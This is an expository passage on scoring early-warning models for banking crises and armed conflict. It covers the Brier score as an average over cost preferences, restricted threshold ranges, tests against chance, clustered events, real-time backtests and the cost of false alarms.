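Researchers can calculate the score at many values of μ and plot the results, as doctors do with decision curves, instead of looking for one value that suits everyone. On a plot of relative usefulness, the model helps at the values of μ where its curve is above zero. Where two models' curves cross, the better model changes, so an official choosing between them only needs to know which side of the crossing their own μ falls on. This is easier than choosing an exact μ.

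Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, propose a version that plots the loss itself against the threshold. They call it a Murphy diagram. They also plot the difference between two models' losses with a 95% confidence band, so a reader can see at which preferences the data really separate the models. If one model has the lower loss at every threshold, it will also have the better average under any proper scoring rule. (A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.)

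Every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted average of the losses at different thresholds. Ehm and colleagues credit this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and to Schervish in 1989. Choosing such a score therefore means choosing how much weight to give officials who weigh misses and false alarms differently, even if the researcher never mentions those preferences.

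### The Brier score as an average over preferences

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities. A forecast of p scores (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so lower is better. The score equals twice the average of L(μ), the loss from misses and false alarms, over all values of μ from 0 to 1, when an official with preference μ warns if p exceeds 1 − μ.

To see why, take one case with a forecast of p. Officials with μ below 1 − p stay silent, and the others warn. If the event happens, the silent officials each lose μ, so the average loss over all officials is

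∫₀^(1−p) μ dμ = (1 − p)²/2

If it doesn't happen, the officials who warned each lose 1 − μ, and the average is

∫_(1−p)^1 (1 − μ) dμ = p²/2

Both are half of the squared error. Averaging over all cases gives

average of L(μ) over μ = Brier score / 2

The forecasts don't have to be calibrated for this to hold. (The theorem in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* omits the factor of two, but the paper's proof includes it, as do Ehm and colleagues.)

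The baseline works the same way. Someone who always forecasts the base rate has a Brier score of P1·P2. The baseline loss, plotted against μ, is a triangle with a base of 1 and a height of P1·P2, so its average is P1·P2/2, again half of the Brier score. The Brier skill score, which forecasters use to compare a model with the base rate, is therefore

1 − Brier score / (P1·P2) = ∫ baseline loss × Ur dμ / ∫ baseline loss dμ

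It is the average of relative usefulness over all preferences, weighted by the baseline loss.

The earlier example, in which all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally common, provides a simple check. With calibrated forecasts, L(μ) is μ(1 − μ)/2, which averages 1/12 over all μ. The Brier score is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6, or twice as large. Relative usefulness is the smaller of μ and 1 − μ, so its unweighted average is 25%. The Brier skill score is higher, at 33%, because it gives more weight to the middle of the scale, where this model is most useful.

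In the cost–loss model, using an even spread over μ means assuming that the damage from an unexpected event is fixed and that the cost of precautions is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full damage. That assumption is hard to defend for an internal investigation. In the European data, 27% of the skill score's weight falls on values of μ below 0.5, where officials consider a false alarm worse than a miss, and only 30% falls on values above 0.8.

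Log loss, another common proper score, spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio, so the range where a miss is as bad as 1 to 2 false alarms counts as much as the range from 10 to 20. This suits rare disasters better, but it also gives weight to extreme ratios in both directions. A model that gives zero probability to an event that then happens has an infinite log loss, because the average includes officials with μ arbitrarily close to 1.

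### Limiting the range of μ

Medical statisticians have objected to the Brier score because it includes thresholds that no doctor would use. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (from 2025) accepts the objection but keeps the averaging, restricting it to a plausible range of thresholds from a to b. The calculation needs only a small change to the forecasts. The researcher raises any forecast below a to a and lowers any forecast above b to b, and then calculates

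average loss = [Brier score of the adjusted forecasts − Brier score of the adjusted outcomes] / [2(b − a)]

The adjusted outcomes are b for events and a for non-events, which is as close to the truth as an adjusted forecast can get.

Suppose an authority is confident only that its μ is between 0.70 and 0.95, so its threshold is between 5% and 30%. A forecast of 60% is scored as 30%, the top of that range, and if a crisis follows, the loss is zero because every official in the range would have warned. A forecast of 10% before a crisis has a loss of (0.9² − 0.7²) / (2 × 0.25), or 0.64. The officials with thresholds between 10% and 30%, who make up 80% of the range, would have missed the crisis, with an average loss of 0.8 each.

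The paper tests the idea on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors can prescribe tamoxifen to women at high risk, but guidelines differ on the risk threshold. An older standard is 1.66%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends 3%. These thresholds imply that a miss is between 32 and 59 times as bad as a false alarm. The paper compares two logit models with two versions of XGBoost, a boosted-tree method. One version was built around a threshold of 2%.

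| Model | Area under the ROC curve | Brier score | Brier score limited to 1.66%–3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without breast density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| Logit with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost built for 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |

The last model has by far the worst Brier score and only the third-largest area, but within the range that doctors dispute, its loss is 18% lower than that of the others. Moderate changes to the range's limits don't alter the ranking. The 18% is a comparison between models, so it doesn't measure how much better any of them is than treating every woman or none. Measuring that requires the average baseline loss over the same range as the denominator, which gives a version of the Brier skill score limited to that range.

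The four bank-distress scores from Peltonen and colleagues given earlier, for μ from 0.6 to 0.9, are enough for a rough version of that calculation. Their average relative usefulness, weighted by baseline loss, is 20%. For an authority that could rule out values of μ below 0.8, the same model's average would be 30%.

A researcher could still choose the limits of the range to favour a particular model. But a range is easier to defend than a single value, and plotting the whole curve lets readers apply their own range. If missing a banking crisis is as bad as 4 to 19 false alarms, the corresponding thresholds are 20% to 5%. Holopainen and Sarlin's percentile outputs would need converting into probabilities before being scored this way.

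## How far a usefulness score can be trusted

In a small sample, a model can score well above zero without containing any information about crises. A model that helps to prevent crises can also score below zero because of assumptions built into the loss.

### Usefulness from random numbers

Sarlin and von Schweinitz generated artificial data in which every period had a 50% chance of being an event, whatever the indicators showed, so the true absolute usefulness was zero. They fitted a probit model, searched for the best threshold, and calculated absolute usefulness on the same data.

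| Observations | Absolute usefulness | Relative usefulness (at least) | Threshold found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.055 | 22% | 0.428 |
| 1,000 | 0.0115 | 4.6% | 0.466 |
| 10,000 | 0.0034 | 1.4% | 0.503 |

The percentages are calculated from the absolute figures. They are minimums, because the baseline loss never exceeds P1·P2, which is at most 0.25.

With 100 observations, a model fitted to pure noise appeared to remove more than a fifth of the baseline loss. Fitting picks the weights that best match chance patterns in the data, which lifts the ROC curve above the diagonal. The search then picks the threshold where that chance gain is largest. Each row describes one simulated dataset, so another draw would give somewhat different figures.

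Testing on new data removes this bias, since chance patterns in the original sample don't repeat. In the simulations where one indicator did matter, average usefulness was higher in-sample than out-of-sample at every sample size. As the data grew, the in-sample score fell towards the true value and the out-of-sample score rose towards it.

### Testing a score against chance

When crises are too rare to set aside much data for testing, researchers can estimate how high a useless indicator would have scored. El-Shagi, Knedlik and von Schweinitz (2013) proposed such a test for the signalling approach in *Predicting financial crises*. *Modelling Macroeconomic Risk* (von Schweinitz, 2013) reprints the paper with its full results.

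The test uses 10,000 artificial histories in which the indicators and the crises are unrelated. In each one, the researcher searches for the best threshold and records its usefulness. The p-value is the share of artificial histories that score at least as well as the real data. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a high score. Because the researcher repeats the search in each history, the comparison accounts for how much searching can raise the score by luck.

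The artificial histories have to resemble real ones. A slow-moving indicator can stay above its threshold for two years by luck and coincide with the run-up to a crisis, which an indicator that jumps about from month to month will hardly ever do. For currency and banking crises, El-Shagi and colleagues kept the real indicators and rearranged the crises. They drew blocks of 12 months at random, then drew countries at random, so crises still came in waves but no longer matched the indicators. In the European debt crisis, all the crises came at the end of the sample, so they kept the crises and generated artificial indicators that moved like the real ones.

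They also combined the signals of many indicators into one composite indicator for each type of crisis. The p-values of these composites depended on how they had chosen the thresholds of the separate indicators.

| Type of event | Thresholds chosen by usefulness | Thresholds chosen by noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Currency crises | below 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Banking crises | 0.002 | 0.216 |
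| Costly asset price booms | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| European debt crises | below 0.001 | 0.112 |

All four composites based on usefulness contain information that is unlikely to be due to chance. Three of them were also significant at the 1% level out of sample.

A high usefulness score doesn't guarantee a low p-value. In the debt-crisis data, foreign assets had a usefulness of 0.18, or 36% of the baseline loss of 0.5, but a p-value of 0.97, meaning that nearly all the artificial indicators scored at least as high. The artificial indicators kept each country's usual level of foreign assets, and the countries that got into trouble had differed from the others in that level all along. Foreign assets therefore helped to show which countries were vulnerable, but not when a crisis was coming.

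Conversely, banking crises had almost no usefulness as a warning of currency crises, yet the result was highly significant. In those data, a banking crisis lasts one month, while each currency crisis requires 25 months of warnings. Even if a banking crisis had preceded every currency crisis, with no false alarms, usefulness would have been only 0.5 − 0.5 × 24/25, or 0.02.

Researchers who try many indicators also need to allow for the number they tried. Of 50 indicators of asset price booms, 17 were significant at the 0.1% level, though chance alone would produce only 0.05 on average. In the out-of-sample test on debt crises, only one of 17 indicators was significant, and El-Shagi and colleagues thought that could easily be chance. But that test was unusually strict because it treated the global shock and the lasting differences between countries as already known.

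Readers need the indicators and the dates of the events to run these tests, because the four counts in a published table aren't enough. Rød, Gåsste and Hegre (2024), in *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems*, found that the data and code behind systems for predicting armed conflict need to be more accessible.

### Fifteen crises, or perhaps one

The 93 events in Holopainen and Sarlin's data come from 15 crises, or about six quarters per crisis. A model that flags one quarter of a run-up will usually flag the next, because credit and house prices move slowly. If events come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n events are worth only

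effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With n = 93 and m = 6.2, the effective number is 93 if ρ is 0, about 26 if ρ is 0.5, and 15 if ρ is 1.

The logit model's hit rate of 80.6% would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points if it were based on 93 independent events, and about 20 points if it were based on 15. Relative usefulness here is the hit rate minus 2.85 times the false-alarm rate, so the model's score of 54% has at least the same margin of error, and more if the false-alarm rate is also uncertain.

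Even 15 may be too many, since most of the 93 events probably come from the run-up to one global crisis. Fifteen countries in the same credit boom provide much less evidence than fifteen separate crises would.

Holopainen and Sarlin measured the uncertainty of their scores in two ways. They repeated the cross-validation 500 times, with a new random split each time. For the real-time test, they bootstrapped the fitting data 500 times for each quarter, drawing countries at random and then blocks of consecutive quarters to preserve the links between neighbouring observations. The table gives relative usefulness at μ = 0.8 and, in brackets, standard errors in percentage points.

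| Method | Cross-validated, one split | Cross-validated, 500 splits | Real-time, one run | Real-time, 500 resamplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 93% | 92% (1.6) | 78% | 37% (13) |
| Support vector machine | 92% | 91% (1.7) | 75% | 12% (18) |
| Neural network | 88% | 90% (2.2) | 76% | 39% (14) |
| Random forest | 74% | 82% (4.2) | 63% | 19% (18) |
| Classification tree | 73% | 64% (2.7) | 12% | 24% (17) |
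| Logit | 54% | 54% (1.8) | 48% | 20% (14) |
| Signal extraction | 6% | 4% (1.4) | −39% | −30% (10) |

The standard errors for the 500 splits are small because every split contains the same 15 crises. They measure only how much a score depends on how the data happened to be split. This helps somewhat in judging a single result, such as the random forest's 74%, which was eight points below its average. The standard errors don't show how well the methods would do in a different set of crises.

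The bootstrap gives much larger standard errors, so most of the differences in the ranking are no longer significant. Among the twelve individual methods, the only significant differences were between signal extraction and the rest. The neural network's 39% was not significantly better than naive Bayes's 5%.

An average of all the methods' outputs, weighted by how well each had done on past data, worked better, scoring 67% with a standard error of 6 points. It was significantly better than nearest neighbours but not significantly better than the neural network. Given this evidence, an authority has more reason to average several models than to look for the best one.

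The bootstrap scores probably understate how well the methods can perform with the full record, because each resampling leaves out about 37% of the data. But the standard errors omit the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of test period, because the test period is always the run-up to 2008, as in Sarlin and von Schweinitz's bootstrap.

### Cross-validated and real-time scores

The classification tree's relative usefulness fell from 73% in cross-validation to 12% in the real-time test, while logit's fell only from 54% to 48%. A tree divides the data into small groups with similar indicators, so it does much better when its training data include the neighbouring quarters. When cross-validation splits the data randomly into ten parts, the quarters just before and just after a given one are both held out with it only about 1% of the time. In the real-time test, the tree missed 49 of the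 91 events.

At the original base rate of 8%, logit's real-time error rates would give a usefulness score of −14%, as calculated earlier, and the tree's would give 19%. Both models did much worse than in cross-validation. The published scores rank logit above the tree, but this doesn't show that logit held up better, because the order reverses at the original base rate.

The real-time test also contains some hindsight. Holopainen and Sarlin allowed for delays in publishing data, but they couldn't undo later revisions to the data. They chose the methods' settings, such as the number of trees in the random forest, by cross-validation on the whole dataset, which includes the 2008 crisis. In the main version of the test, the models also learned from pre-crisis labels that no one could have assigned at the time, because doing so required knowing that a crisis would follow.

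When they removed that last advantage by dropping the most recent quarters from the fitting data, average relative usefulness fell from 46% to 32%. They also had to drop one indicator, which may explain part of the fall. The ranking of the methods changed little. The 32% is closer to what an official could have achieved at the time, but the settings still reflect later knowledge.

Leaving out difficult cases can raise a score too. Holopainen and Sarlin repeated the cross-validated comparison without the forecasts that were statistically indistinguishable from the threshold. Four methods then scored 100%. For one of them, the extreme learning machine, only 287 of the 1,152 quarters remained, with 54 of the 93 events. Borderline forecasts are still worth marking for further scrutiny. In the United Kingdom, doing so would have pointed to possible danger four quarters earlier. But an authority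 also has to decide what to do in borderline quarters, so a score should include them.

A fairer form of cross-validation would hold out whole crises, along with the calm quarters around them. El-Shagi and colleagues did something similar for the debt crisis by setting each country's thresholds from the other ten countries. Even then, the fitting and test data are still linked when one shock hits all the countries at once.

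### Warnings that prevent the event

The score assumes that a warning has no effect on whether the event happens. This is true of ice on a road, which forms whether or not the road authority has been warned. But if a financial authority heeds a warning and prevents the crisis, the warning counts as a false alarm.

If officials had acted on the logit model's warnings and turned some of its 75 hits into calm quarters, those warnings would have been scored as false alarms. At μ = 0.8, each such quarter would reduce the model's gain of 40.2 units over never warning by one unit, because losing the hit subtracts 0.8 and adding the false alarm subtracts another 0.2.

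| Event quarters averted | Hits | False alarms | Relative usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 99 | 54% |
| 25 | 50 | 124 | 28% |
| 50 | 25 | 149 | −28% |

A model whose warnings averted two-thirds of the dangers it detected would appear to be worse than useless.

Tests on historical data avoid most of this problem, because nobody could act on a model that didn't exist yet, though authorities may still have acted on other signs of danger. The distortion becomes more serious once a model is in regular use.

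Evidence from armed conflict suggests caution about explaining false alarms as successful prevention. According to *Warning without response*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, many places on the verge of conflict lack the capacity to respond quickly, and prevention often starts only when the consequences of inaction are impossible to ignore. If few warnings lead to timely action, few false alarms can be wars that someone prevented. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe what would have happened without preventive action.

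An authority can limit the uncertainty by recording what it did after each warning. It can then calculate the score twice, once counting every false alarm as a mistake and once counting those followed by serious action as hits. If officials had acted on 20 of the logit model's 99 false alarms, the two scores would be 54% and 67%. The true figure would lie between them, unless action had also prevented events the model failed to flag.

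### Early and late warnings

A usefulness score counts every correct signal within the warning window equally. In Holopainen and Sarlin's data, a signal three years before a crisis counts as much as one five quarters before it. If the window runs up to the crisis, a warning two years ahead counts as much as one a quarter ahead, although the authority can do much more with the earlier warning.

Late warnings are usually easier to get right, so a score that gives early and late warnings equal credit favours late ones. Mueller and Rauh (2016), in *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, compare a model that uses newspaper articles to forecast the outbreak of civil war a year ahead with a crude rule that predicts war wherever one is already under way. The crude rule is very accurate because a year of civil war is typically followed by another. They estimate that waiting until war breaks out reduces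 the interventions needed per success from five to three. But wars are much harder to stop than to prevent. If early and late interventions cost the same, acting early is better when an early success is worth more than 1.7 times as much as a late one.

Sarlin's observation weights, described earlier for large banks, can correct for timing. For a six-quarter window, a researcher could give the earliest quarter a weight of 6, the next a weight of 5, and so on down to 1. A model that flags only the first three quarters would have a hit rate of 71%, and one that flags only the last three would have 29%. Without the weights, both have 50%. Dividing the weights by their average of 3.5 keeps the total importance of events unchanged. Ideally, the weights would follow the share of the damage that action could still prevent at each point, but that share is as uncertain as the other costs that determine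 μ. Calculating a separate score for each distance from the crisis avoids choosing weights but leaves fewer events per score.

### What correct warnings cost

The loss charges nothing for a hit. As shown earlier, this does no harm if the price of a miss allows for the precautions that the authority didn't take. The same correction works when acting before a real crisis costs more than responding to a false alarm. Let h be the cost of a hit, f the cost of a false alarm, and d the cost of a miss. Then

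loss = h·P1 + (d − h)·P1·T1 + f·P2·T2

If a miss costs d, a hit costs h and a false alarm costs f, every event costs at least h under any model. A miss therefore adds only d − h, and the right preference is μ = (d − h) / (d − h + f). With d = 10, h = 4 and f = 1, μ is 0.86. Someone who overlooked the cost of hits would use 0.91 and warn too often.

The harder problem is that costs don't arise quarter by quarter, since eight signals in a row may start only one investigation. If the logit model's 99 false alarms came in spells of about four quarters, they would have led to about 25 unnecessary investigations, and counting 99 would overstate the model's cost.

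Counting whole crises and spells of false alarms, instead of quarters, would match the costs better. The score would then be based on at most 15 events and look much less precise, which would reflect the evidence more accurately.

### False alarms and trust

Giving every false alarm the same weight implies that the tenth does as much harm as the first. But if officials stop listening after the ninth, they may lose the benefit of the next correct warning.

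Civil war breaks out in roughly 2% of country-years. Mueller and Rauh's model catches almost 90% of outbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 20%, but because outbreaks are so rare, only about one in 12 warnings is correct. By the usual formula, the model is better than never warning if a missed war is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm, a condition many people would accept. The warnings could still fail in practice if nobody reads them. Mueller and Rauh say that governments and international agencies have very little tolerance for false alarms because money and especially attention are scarce, but they don't measure how much each false alarm reduces that tolerance.

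Suppose officials act on a share a of the warnings. The gain over never warning becomes

gain = a × [μ × hits − (1 − μ) × false alarms] / N

If a is fixed, the best threshold stays the same and only the gain shrinks. If a falls as false alarms accumulate, the best threshold is higher than 1 − μ, because each extra false alarm also reduces the value of the hits.

In a hypothetical but plausible case, officials act on a share of each model's warnings equal to the share that proved correct in the past. That share is 43% for the logit model, so its cross-validated score falls from 54% to 23%. The random forest's share is 86%, so its score falls only from 74% to 64%. The gap between the two scores doubles because the random forest gives so few false alarms.

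An authority can give each action its own μ, so that a public warning requires a much higher probability than a private investigation. It can also set a limit on false alarms and choose the model that detects the most events within that limit.

Mueller and Rauh (2022), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, go beyond scoring warnings and feed their forecasts of conflict risk into a model of the decision to intervene. Their framework is static, so it leaves out loss of trust, which builds up over time. A model that included it would have to track how each warning affects the response to later ones. This would need records of how officials responded and which warnings proved correct.
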